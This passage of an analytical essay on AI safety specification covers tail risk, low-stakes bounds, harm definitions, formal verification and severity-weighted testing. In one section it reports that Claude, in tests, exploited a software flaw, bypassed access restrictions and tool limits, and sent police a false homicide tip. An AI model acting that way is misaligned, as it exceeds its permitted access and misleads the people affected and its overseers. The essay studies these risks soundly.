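Weitzman then removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value civilisation at 100 times consumption per person, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption, and under his assumptions about how people value money, one more unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much there as it is today. If they value it at 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent and one more unit is worth a million times as much. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any finite amount of data, the average rises without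 limit as the value put on civilisation rises. He expected other ways of removing the infinity to have the same flaw, leaving large numbers that depend on "parameters that we really do not understand".

For AI, the observations are test results and past incidents, and the unknown width is how much damage a failure can cause. Weitzman allowed one exception, for cases where strong prior knowledge sets an upper limit on the total damage. Developers have that knowledge about a spelling corrector, but probably not about an agent that can operate a power grid.

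William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He added in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that a heavy tail makes the average infinite only if the harm also grows fast enough as consumption approaches zero. He thought Weitzman's formula for harm was unrealistic near zero consumption. The formula implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million.

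Nordhaus also measured the tail of ten-year falls in output per person, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for falls of more than about 15 percent, and about 2.4 for those of more than 70 percent. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if people's risk aversion, which sets how fast money gains value as they get poorer, were at least 4, which seemed too high to him.

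Nordhaus's figures support a narrower margin. His formula uses the exponent of the probability density, but he measured the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is higher by one. When the definitions match, the threshold for risk aversion is 3 instead of 4. For the most extreme falls it is about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, and Weitzman's calculations use a risk aversion of 2. Nordhaus's conclusion that nobody has yet found a "loaded gun" still holds, but the data can't rule one out for the largest disasters. Nobody can make the same estimate for AI, because there are no past AI catastrophes to fit a tail to. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" in a list of other events that could have a dangerous tail.

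He also suggested a test. Suppose planners decide how far from a fault to allow buildings by considering every earthquake likely within 100 years, then repeat the analysis for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance settles, the tail matters but the planners can still reach a decision. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 without settling, no best policy exists. A developer can do the same by raising the maximum severity weight tenfold and checking whether the preferred model changes.

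An unlimited tail can also leave a decision unaffected. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would not affect which policy is best. Similarly, a catastrophe that is equally likely with either of two AI models doesn't help a developer choose between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule by the philosopher Mark Colyvan that uses this idea. The rule takes the difference in value between two options in each possible state of the world, then averages those differences, which avoids subtracting one infinite average from another.

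### When no single decision matters much

In many settings, no single decision can do much harm. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined such a setting in 2021 and called it low-stakes. The goal in this setting is to keep the system's total loss, compared with a model that does what people want, within a limit:

**total loss is at most of order ρ × k × √T**

T is the number of decisions the system makes, and ρ is the most harm any one decision can cause, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. The retraining delay, k, is also counted in decisions, so a decision at step t + k can benefit from everything learned up to step t.

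Average behaviour is enough when ρ and k are small, because the loss per decision is of order ρk / √T, which shrinks as the number of decisions T grows. When people start making a new kind of request, the system may handle it badly for a while, but each mistake does little harm and retraining soon corrects the problem. The developer doesn't have to foresee the new requests, and a frequency-weighted measure of recent traffic is good enough. The square root comes from a standard result about learning from a stream of examples, which mathematicians have proved only for simple (convex) problems. Christiano expected something similar to hold for neural networks.

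If a decision can cause at most 1 unit of harm and retraining lags by 1,000 decisions, then after a billion decisions ρk / √T is about 0.03 units per decision, the same as Model 1's expected harm. If one decision can cause 100 million units of harm, it rises to over three million units per decision. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10²⁵ decisions, or some 11 trillion years at 2.5 billion decisions a day.

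The product ρk is the damage that a system can do before retraining takes effect, so a large service can have high stakes even if each decision is minor. If a service handles 2.5 billion requests a day and each one can do a dollar of damage, a one-day delay in retraining could allow $2.5 billion of damage. Christiano also warned that a world with only small decisions isn't necessarily safe, because things could get worse in thousands of tiny steps that people don't understand.

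If one decision can be irreversible, the bound rules nothing out. ρ is then everything there is to lose, and the bound is a multiple of ρ, so a system that destroyed everything on its first day would still satisfy it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a similar flaw in many guarantees for learning systems. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent can make a mistake it can never undo and end up in Hell, where every action is equally bad. Some guarantees require only that an agent do as well as it can from its current position, so an agent in Hell still meets them.

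Christiano thought that the alignment problem could be split roughly into low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. He started with low stakes because he could define that part precisely and did not yet know how to formulate the other. Backups and limits on what an agent can do reduce ρ just as they reduce severity weights, so they can move some systems into the low-stakes part. For the remaining systems, developers need some way of counting catastrophes.

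### Small chances of enormous harm

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any method of weighing tiny chances of enormous harm has an unwelcome consequence. Their main example is about extra years of life, but they note that the argument also works for harms. A sequence of harms could begin with one certain death, followed by a 99.9 percent chance of ten deaths, then a 99.8 percent chance of 100, with each change multiplying the deaths by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth of itself. Every change seems to make things worse, but after 50,000 changes the chance that anybody dies is less than one in 10²¹.

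Someone who agrees that every change is for the worse must prefer one certain death to that last, almost negligible chance of a vast number of deaths. Beckstead and Thomas call this view reckless. Someone who disagrees at some point is timid, and must say that no increase in the number of deaths, however large, could outweigh a slight fall in the probability. The only alternative is to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and think their arguments count especially strongly against timidity about harms.

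Minimizing expected harm is reckless and easy to manipulate if severity weights have no upper limit. Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) describes a stranger who threatens to start a nuclear war unless you hand over your wallet. If there's a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real and the war would kill several billion people, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths on average. Severity-weighted testing allocates tests in proportion to the harm at stake, so whoever claimed the most extreme harm from one kind of request could direct almost all of the tests to it.

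### Capping the weight

The simplest solution is to cap the severity weight at the loss of everything. Deaths already have such a cap. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) notes that pandemic death tolls look like data with an infinite average, but no disease can kill more people than are alive.

A cap makes the average finite, but the average may then depend mostly on the cap. The table shows the average harm for Pareto distributions with a smallest harm of 1 unit, counting any harm above the cap as equal to the cap.

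| Tail exponent | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 10 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 200,000 | Infinite |
| 1 | 15 | 24 | Infinite |
| 1.1 | 8.5 | 10 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If two people disagree about the cap by a factor of 10,000, their estimates of the average will differ by less than a factor of two when the exponent is 1 or more, but by a factor of 100 when it is 0.5. Weitzman's warning applies in full in the second case. At any exponent, a higher cap also means more testing, because the number of examples that conformal methods need grows in proportion to the largest possible loss.

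People could easily disagree about the cap by a factor of 10,000. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all future generations from existing. Beckstead and Thomas point out that total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, puts no upper limit on the value of creating good lives. Setting the cap at eight billion deaths leaves out future generations, which is a moral choice, though it may be a reasonable one for a regulator.

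If total harm were capped, rather than the harm of each failure, a new disaster would matter less in a world that had already suffered several. Beckstead and Thomas show a similar problem for value. If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people here can depend on how well things have gone in remote galaxies. A developer can avoid the problem with total harm by capping each failure separately and adding up the results.

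### Ignoring tiny probabilities

People often ignore small risks. Smith gives the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient without considering that the trip might kill someone. A rule based on this habit would drop every outcome whose probability is below some threshold and calculate expected harm from the rest. This deals with the stranger's threat, but the result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes.

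In Smith's example, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall that has a one in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. The asbestos is equally likely to be blue or brown, and both kinds are equally dangerous. If the threshold for ignoring a risk is one in 15,000, the homeowner has to consider asbestos but may ignore blue and brown asbestos when considering each separately. An AI company could likewise divide catastrophes into kinds until each was rare enough to ignore, as with the tiered limits described earlier. If the divisions are fine enough, every outcome falls below the threshold and no outcomes remain to average.

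Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting that avoids this problem. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed share at each end, except to break ties. For harms, this discards the worst cases, which CVaR keeps. If a developer ignored the worst one in a million requests in the running example, Model 1's expected harm would be about 0.019 units and Model 2's about 0.001. Model 2 would look 19 times safer, even though it does 33 times as much harm as Model 1 when all requests are counted.

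The developer would also have to apply the threshold to the whole life of the service, since a failure rate that sounds negligible per request can mean failures every day. Few of the catastrophes people worry about would then fall below it.

Ignoring even a tiny probability can be wrong. Smith imagines choosing one revolver at random from a huge number, only one of which has a bullet in one chamber, and firing it at an innocent person. With enough revolvers, this is less likely to kill someone than driving to the pharmacy, yet most people would drive and wouldn't fire. Smith's explanation is that a fatal crash requires something to go wrong, such as the brakes failing, whereas the revolver can kill someone without anything going wrong. He proposes judging risks by how abnormal the outcome would be. A language model that picks its words partly at random seems closer to the revolver. If it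 has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a lethal answer, an unlucky draw is enough to produce one. On Smith's account, a developer probably couldn't ignore that chance.

Weitzman would object to thresholds for a different reason. In his model, a vaguer estimate of a tiny probability makes the tail heavier, so the extreme outcome matters more. A rule that ignores speculative risks therefore ignores risks that his model gives more weight because people know little about them.

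### Putting catastrophe first

Some people think that no number of headaches is as bad as a death. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters match. A developer could rank models by catastrophic harm and use lesser harms only to break ties. Like tiered limits, this doesn't require deciding how many lesser harms are as bad as one catastrophe.

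Giving a death infinite weight doesn't achieve this. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) describes a doctor with three medicines that would each cure a fatal disease but might also kill the patient, with probabilities of 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, all three have the same infinite expected harm, which gives the doctor no reason to choose the safest. For the same reason, an infinite weight on critical failures would make Model 1 and Model 2 equally bad.

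Keeping two separate totals solves this problem. The doctor compares the chances of death first and picks the third medicine. But even a tiny difference in the first total overrides everything in the second. Smith notes that under this rule you should never drive to the pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, since the trip might kill someone. In the running example, a model that failed on all everyday and sensitive requests would rank above Model 1 if its critical failure rate were lower by one part in a million. The top-ranked system might well refuse everything, unless refusals can also cause catastrophes.

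Smith considers ignoring any chance of a death below a threshold, so that headaches count again. That brings back the asbestos problem, which he tries to solve by using abnormality instead of probability to decide which risks to ignore. Abnormality seems hard for a tester to measure.

Strict priority is more workable if the developer ranks two models by lesser harms whenever tests can't distinguish their critical failure rates. If each model handles 1,000 critical requests without a failure, either rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, so most comparisons would come down to lesser harms. The ranking would then depend on how many tests the developer ran.

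### Limiting the probability alone

A developer can also define what counts as a catastrophe and limit the probability of one, regardless of its size. A probability can't exceed 1, so its average is always finite, and the rule of three applies without any severity weight.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, take this approach for systems that learn as they go. Each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the system tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is the probability of never having a catastrophe. It may ask a mentor, such as a human expert, for help. They prove that in general any learning method either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn, they give a method that does nearly as well as the mentor and needs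 to ask less and less often. Unlike Christiano's square-root bound, which lets a system learn from its own mistakes, this guarantee relies on a mentor who already knows how to avoid the irreversible ones.

This approach treats all catastrophes alike, as a legal threshold in deaths or dollars does. It ranks a 1.0 in a billion chance of human extinction as better than a 1.1 in a billion chance of killing 1,000 people. This is timidity in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, because a slightly lower probability outweighs any difference in size.

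Setting separate limits for larger catastrophes reduces the problem, and the regulator can use the tail exponent to work out how quickly the limits need to fall. The limit that HSE used for industrial sites allows accidents that kill at least N people at a frequency inversely proportional to N, which is a tail exponent of exactly 1. A site exactly at that limit for every death toll would have infinite expected deaths if accidents had no maximum size, and about 0.2 a year if the maximum were eight billion deaths.

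## Does weighting by harm only move the specification problem from inputs to consequences?

Capping severity weights, ranking harms and limiting the probability of catastrophe all assume that somebody can define harm and predict which answers will cause it. That is a specification problem, since testers can't check a system until somebody has written down what it must not do. A developer who weights by harm still needs that definition and those predictions, even though a single rule to keep harm low seems easier to specify than separate rules for recipes, payments and poisons.

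### What each guarantee needs

A bound on failures requires specifying the mix of requests and a test for failure. A bound on expected harm also requires the mix, but it replaces the test with three other items.

| To specify | Bound on failures | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests (P) | Needed | Needed |
| A test for failure | Needed | Follows from the next three items |
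| A world model, from outputs to their effects | | Needed |
| A definition of harm | | Needed |
| Severity weights | | Needed |

Weighting by harm therefore lengthens the list from two items to four. A developer who keeps a yes-or-no test alongside the weights, as in the running example, needs five items in total.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because a test for failure usually contains rough versions of the other three items. For example, a moderator who fails an answer for recommending a double dose of a painkiller knows what that dose can do to the liver, regards liver damage as a harm and thinks it serious enough to fail the answer. The verdict depends on all of these judgments, even though nobody wrote them down. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as measuring whether a model's answer makes harm more or less likely and how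 severe the harm would be. It then reduces this to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Anyone who answers yes or no has already judged the consequences, using an unwritten world model.

In reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then check them. But building the model also takes more knowledge. A moderator only has to sort answers into two categories, whereas somebody calculating expected harm has to know how often a double dose damages the liver and how bad the damage is.

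### From an answer to its effects

The link between an answer and its effects is probably the hardest part to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. They expect a robust version of this rule to need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts in complicated ways. A narrower rule would forbid only advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking it would require a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which is difficult when nobody understands its inner workings.

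With agents, even a complete record of the task and the output may not settle whether any harm was done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its model Claude took on real systems during tests and everyday internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases it had identified did minimal real-world harm, and rated them much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

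In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude had seen nobody, and it left the name and contact fields blank.

Filling in a web form is an ordinary task for an agent, so a tester who set severity weights from the task alone would have given it a low one. Reading the tip would not have helped much either, because words that are harmless on a practice page could send detectives after the wrong person if submitted to a police website. The harm depends on whether the site is real and on what the police do with anonymous tips, and neither fact appears in the task or the output. The case therefore counts against specifying inputs, much as the earlier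 page-numbering request did, and it also shows how much a world model would have to contain.

Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This didn't involve a better world model. An agent that can't reach a police website can't use it to mislead the police, whatever its instructions. Like backups and read-only access, cutting access shortens the list of possible consequences, so that somebody can specify the ones that remain.

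### When has an action harmed someone?

Suppose a patient dies after following a chatbot's advice. To decide whether the advice harmed the patient, we need to know whether it caused the death and how the patient should have fared otherwise. A definition of harm therefore needs an account of causation and a baseline to compare the outcome against.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, start from a yes-or-no definition that they had published earlier. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

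1. The person ends up below a default level of wellbeing.
2. The action, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

They add a third condition for what they call strict harm, that the outcome is no better than what the alternative would have led to. They think this condition rarely matters and leave it out from then on.

The second condition depends on what "caused" means. Lawyers and doctors often use a but-for test, in which an action caused a death if the person would have lived without it. The test fails when something else would have killed the person anyway. If a drug kills a patient whom the disease would have killed a week later, the drug did not cause the death under this test. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by using a definition by Halpern. It lets us hold some actual facts fixed, here that the disease did not kill the patient, and ask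 what would have happened without the drug. The patient would have lived, so the drug caused the death.

*Quantifying Harm* then turns the definition into an amount:

**harm = (the default or the value of the better outcome, whichever is lower) − the value of what happened**

If several alternatives would have been better, the largest difference counts. If the action didn't cause the outcome, or the difference is negative, the harm is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a customer has a $100 restaurant bill, for which the customary tip is $20, but she has only $5 in cash and no way of getting more. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, because $5 was the best she could have done. If she had $30 and left $20, she would do no harm, although the waiter would have preferred $30.

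The paper's main medical example shows how much depends on the details. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the other 40 percent, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Under either treatment, 20 percent of patients die, yet doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Richens, Beard and Thompson, who proposed the example, explained this preference by comparing each treatment with no treatment and applying the but-for test. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once, take a cured patient as the default and assume that the options' effects are independent.

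- Treatment 2 kills 20 percent of patients. Half of them would have died of the disease anyway, so the but-for test counts 10 percent as harmed. Beckers and colleagues count all 20 percent.
- Patients on Treatment 1 die in 20 percent of cases. Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of them, so choosing Treatment 1 harmed 16 percent. The other 4 percent would have died whatever the doctor did.
- Without treatment, 50 percent die. Both treatments would have failed 8 percent of these patients (0.4 × 0.2), so by the same reasoning doing nothing harms 46 percent.

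| | Patients who die | Harmed, with no treatment as the baseline | Harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Both methods explain why doctors prefer Treatment 1, but they give completely different results for the last row. Beckers and colleagues object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so a rule of minimising harm would favour neglect over Treatment 2. The same objection applies to a chatbot that refuses to answer. If the baseline is doing nothing, the imaginary medical adviser who recommended nothing would count as perfectly safe, even though it did worse than every AI system in the earlier study.

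Changing the baseline can also reverse a decision when nobody disputes the causes. In another of the paper's examples, a doctor can prescribe medication, which reliably keeps a patient at half of full health, or operate, which restores full health but carries a small risk of death. Suppose the risk is 1 percent, full health is worth 1 and death is worth 0. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 units of harm and the operation does 0.01 on average, so the doctor should operate. If the default is half health, because the patient has lived with the medication for years and regards that as normal, the medication does no harm and the operation does 0.005 on average. The doctor should then prescribe the medication, although the probabilities and outcomes are the same.

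No test of a chatbot could show which baseline is right for judging harm. A person with chest pain who gets mediocre advice might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or gone to bed. The advice could be harmful compared with seeing a doctor and helpful compared with going to bed. The developer has to choose a baseline, and the severity weights depend on that choice.

Adding up harm over many people requires more choices. Two policies can each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but Beckers and colleagues think people would judge them very differently if one policy's victims all came from a single poor community. They propose a penalty whenever the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin, so somebody has to specify the groups, the margin and the penalty. They also consider weighting probabilities the way people perceive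 them, but people ignore some small risks, such as a fatal crash on an ordinary drive, and exaggerate others. They leave policymakers to decide how far to follow these habits.

### Harm inside a formal specification

The most ambitious plan for specifying consequences is Dalrymple and colleagues' guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does. The specification should include society's limits on risk, such as how many times a year an event of a given size may happen, as British regulators did for industrial sites. The group, which includes Halpern, thinks these limits should ideally come from collective deliberation, and cites the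 causal definition of harm as one candidate for the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. At the bottom there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Higher up are probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully checked, and above those are models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers already write adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people or the world economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to supply the model. A highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence, so they suggest a more cautious model that lists a range of things each person might do. The verifier then has to check the specification against all of them.

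That is sensible for a robot that has to avoid people who might step in any direction. For a chatbot it would be very restrictive, because a reader might use a chemistry answer to poison somebody. A specification that ruled out every answer some reader could misuse would rule out much of a school textbook. To allow that material, the developer has to state how likely the misuse is, which again requires a detailed model of human behaviour.

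Replacing harm with a simpler proxy doesn't solve the specification problem either. A proxy such as "mentions no dangerous chemical" may track harm well in ordinary traffic but stop doing so once a developer trains a system intensively to satisfy it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

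Errors in the world model also limit what a proof can guarantee. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million, that bound is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but 37 percent over a million. Severity weights make the problem worse. Suppose a world model is wrong about one request in a million and, in the worst case, each error means missing a disaster of 100 million units. The true expected harm could then be 100 units per request higher than the calculated figure, while the target in the running example is 0.03.

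Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has been trying to build the tools for this approach since mid-2024. The programme first planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that checks the AI's output against a specification.

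The programme has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, who wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved £18 million into verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and ends in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its total budget as £59 million and lists cybersecurity funding as open.

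ARIA started with cybersecurity because it was urgent and gave quick feedback, not because anyone there had concluded that harm was impossible to specify. But the choice also avoids most of the difficulty, because a firewall's designers can specify which connections it must block without modelling people or defining harm. There is good evidence that formal methods work on such problems. In an American military research programme, formally verified components, including a small operating system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. For fields where people argue about causes, such as epidemiology and climate, Ammann suggests that the goal may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent, though a consistent model of an epidemic could still be wrong about how many people die.

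Her plan also mentions limiting the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", a baseline that Beckers and colleagues reject for medicine. This baseline makes more sense for a power grid, where the existing controller keeps running if the new one does nothing. She expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore studies how to help people check specifications and how the people affected can agree on acceptable levels of risk.

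### Why consequences might still be easier to specify

The strongest argument for specifying consequences is that they are fewer than requests and change more slowly. The Department of Transportation's six grades cover the injuries from every kind of road accident, and its value for preventing a death has risen by about 56 percent since 2012. The mix of requests in usage logs, by contrast, keeps shifting, and a small change of wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. Nobody can list every way to ask for help with a poisoning, but the harm to specify is the same in each case.

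The consequences of a whole system are sometimes easier to specify than the behaviour of its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can formally define correct object recognition for the car's vision software, since that would require defining what a pedestrian looks like. But engineers can formally specify the safety of the whole car, for instance as a rule about collisions.

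This argument works better for the list of harms than for the world model. The main kinds of harm, such as death, injury and lost money, may stay the same for decades, but every tool that an agent can use adds ways to cause them. The false tip to the police was a familiar kind of harm that came about in a way nobody had planned for. A rule about collisions can also rely on physics to predict whether two objects will meet, but there is no comparable theory of what people do with advice.

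Rough magnitudes can sometimes make up for this. In the earlier break-even calculation, a developer needed only a rough weight for critical failures to choose between Model 1 and Model 2.

A developer can also err on the side of setting weights too high. If every estimated weight is at least as high as the true one, the calculated expected harm is at least as high as the true expected harm, so any upper limit on the calculated harm also holds for the true harm. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want world models to overestimate possible effects where feasible. But a weight that is ten times too high requires ten times as many clean tests, and the developer may have to add a filter that makes the system less useful by rejecting many harmless questions.

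Overestimating harm is cautious only when the developer wants to stay under a limit. It can mislead a developer choosing between two systems. If a critical failure did a million units of harm, Model 2 would do less harm than Model 1 (0.012 units per request against 0.020), but a developer who assumed 100 million would pick Model 1. When refusing can also hurt someone, neither overestimating nor underestimating is safe. Exaggerating the danger of answering a question about an overdose leads to more refusals, some of which could be fatal.

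### Errors in frequency and errors in weight

People who distrust harm weights often prefer frequencies because frequencies can be measured. But frequency and weight enter the formula for expected harm only as a product, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the result. In the running example, critical requests add 1 unit per request to Model 2's expected harm. They would add 10 units if critical requests were ten times as common as the developer thought, or if a critical failure were ten times as bad, and 100 units if both were true.

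So an engineer who rejects severity weights because they could be off by a factor of ten should be equally worried about the frequency of rare, dangerous requests, which a developer may know no better before release. A tenfold error in the frequency of critical requests changes Model 2's failure probability by less than one part in 10,000, because critical requests hardly count towards it. For the same reason, a bound on that probability gives almost no information about the requests that cause nearly all of Model 2's harm.

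If the errors in the frequency and the weight are independent, their product is less uncertain than multiplying the two error factors would suggest. Suppose a developer thinks that the frequency and the weight could each easily be ten times too high or too low. Errors in a product add on a logarithmic scale, where independent errors partly cancel, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 26 rather than 100. Model 2's critical requests would then plausibly add between 0.04 and 26 units per request, and even the low end is above the target of 0.03.

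More data reduces errors in the frequencies more than errors in the weights. A company with a live service can count critical requests in its logs, and its estimate of their frequency improves as traffic grows, but a billion more requests would not help it work out how many people a successful poisoning kills. However, a frequency can jump overnight when a trick for getting past a model's safeguards spreads online, whereas a weight doesn't. A developer worried about accidents should therefore probably spend more effort on the weights, and one worried about attackers should focus more on the frequencies.

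### A limit that holds for any mix

If a developer's estimate of the mix of requests is less reliable than its severity weights, it can do without the estimate. It can instead require that the failure probability on each request be no higher than a limit ε divided by that request's severity weight. The expected severity-weighted failure rate per request is then at most ε for any mix.

1. Expected harm is the sum of P(x) × p(x) × w(x) over all requests.
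2. If p(x) is at most ε / w(x), then p(x) × w(x) is at most ε for every request.
3. Expected harm is therefore at most the sum of P(x) × ε. The frequencies add up to 1, so this is ε.

**If p(x) ≤ ε / w(x) for every request x, expected harm is at most ε for any mix of requests.**

The condition cannot be loosened, because if p(x) were higher than ε / w(x) for even one request, a mix made up entirely of that request would exceed the limit.

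This is the closest thing to a literal transfer of the specification problem from inputs to consequences. The developer doesn't have to know anything about how often people ask for what, and only has to get the severity weights right. The price is very high. With ε set at 0.03, the limits in the running example are:

| Request | Severity weight | Highest failure rate for any mix | Clean tests needed | Model 1's failure rate |
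|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1 | 3% | 100 | 1% |
| Sensitive | 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| Critical | 100 million | 3 in ten billion | 10 billion | 0.1% |

Model 1 meets the limit of 0.03 with the usual mix of requests, but it fails on critical requests more than three million times as often as this standard allows. If the developer knows that one request in ten million is critical, and lets critical requests use up the whole allowance of 0.03, the permitted failure rate on them is 0.03 / (10⁻⁷ × 10⁸) = 0.003, or 0.3 percent. Knowing the frequency raises the permitted rate by a factor of ten million, which is one divided by the frequency.

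Weights are still useful when the mix of requests is unknown. A developer who knew only the largest weight would have to reduce the failure rate to three in ten billion on every kind of request, even requests for recipes. With a weight for each kind, everyday answers can fail 3 percent of the time, and only the critical ones have to meet the extreme standard. But nobody can yet calculate such a low failure rate for a language model from its parts, as aircraft manufacturers do for aircraft, and showing it by testing would take ten billion critical requests without a failure, far more than any tester could write.

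Between knowing the mix exactly and knowing nothing, a developer may be able to put a ceiling on how common critical requests could become. If they use up the whole allowance, the limits are:

| Largest share of critical requests | Highest failure rate on them | Clean critical tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 10 million | 10 million |
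| Every request | 3 in ten billion | 10 billion |

A ceiling of one in 100,000 allows critical requests to become 100 times as common as they are now, but it requires 100 times as many tests. Language models could write and grade that many, although grading mistakes would matter at such low failure rates. A company can also enforce a ceiling, for example by restricting its most dangerous capabilities to vetted customers. Replacing the exact mix of requests with a ceiling therefore takes considerably fewer tests than the bottom row of the table suggests.

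Tests that find no failures don't quite establish the limit, though, because the limit applies to every request and a sample shows only an average. Since wording matters so much, a developer who no longer worries about the mix of subjects still has to worry about the mix of wordings within each.

The limit also depends on what counts as harm when a system refuses. If the baseline is doing nothing, refusing a critical request causes no harm, and a system can meet the limit by refusing all of them, provided that it recognises them reliably enough. Suppose instead that the baseline is a well-informed patient and a refusal does a million units of harm, 1 percent of the worst outcome. The system may then refuse no more than three critical requests in 100 million, and it has to answer practically all the others correctly. A system that refuses them all would exceed the limit by a factor of more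 than 30 million.
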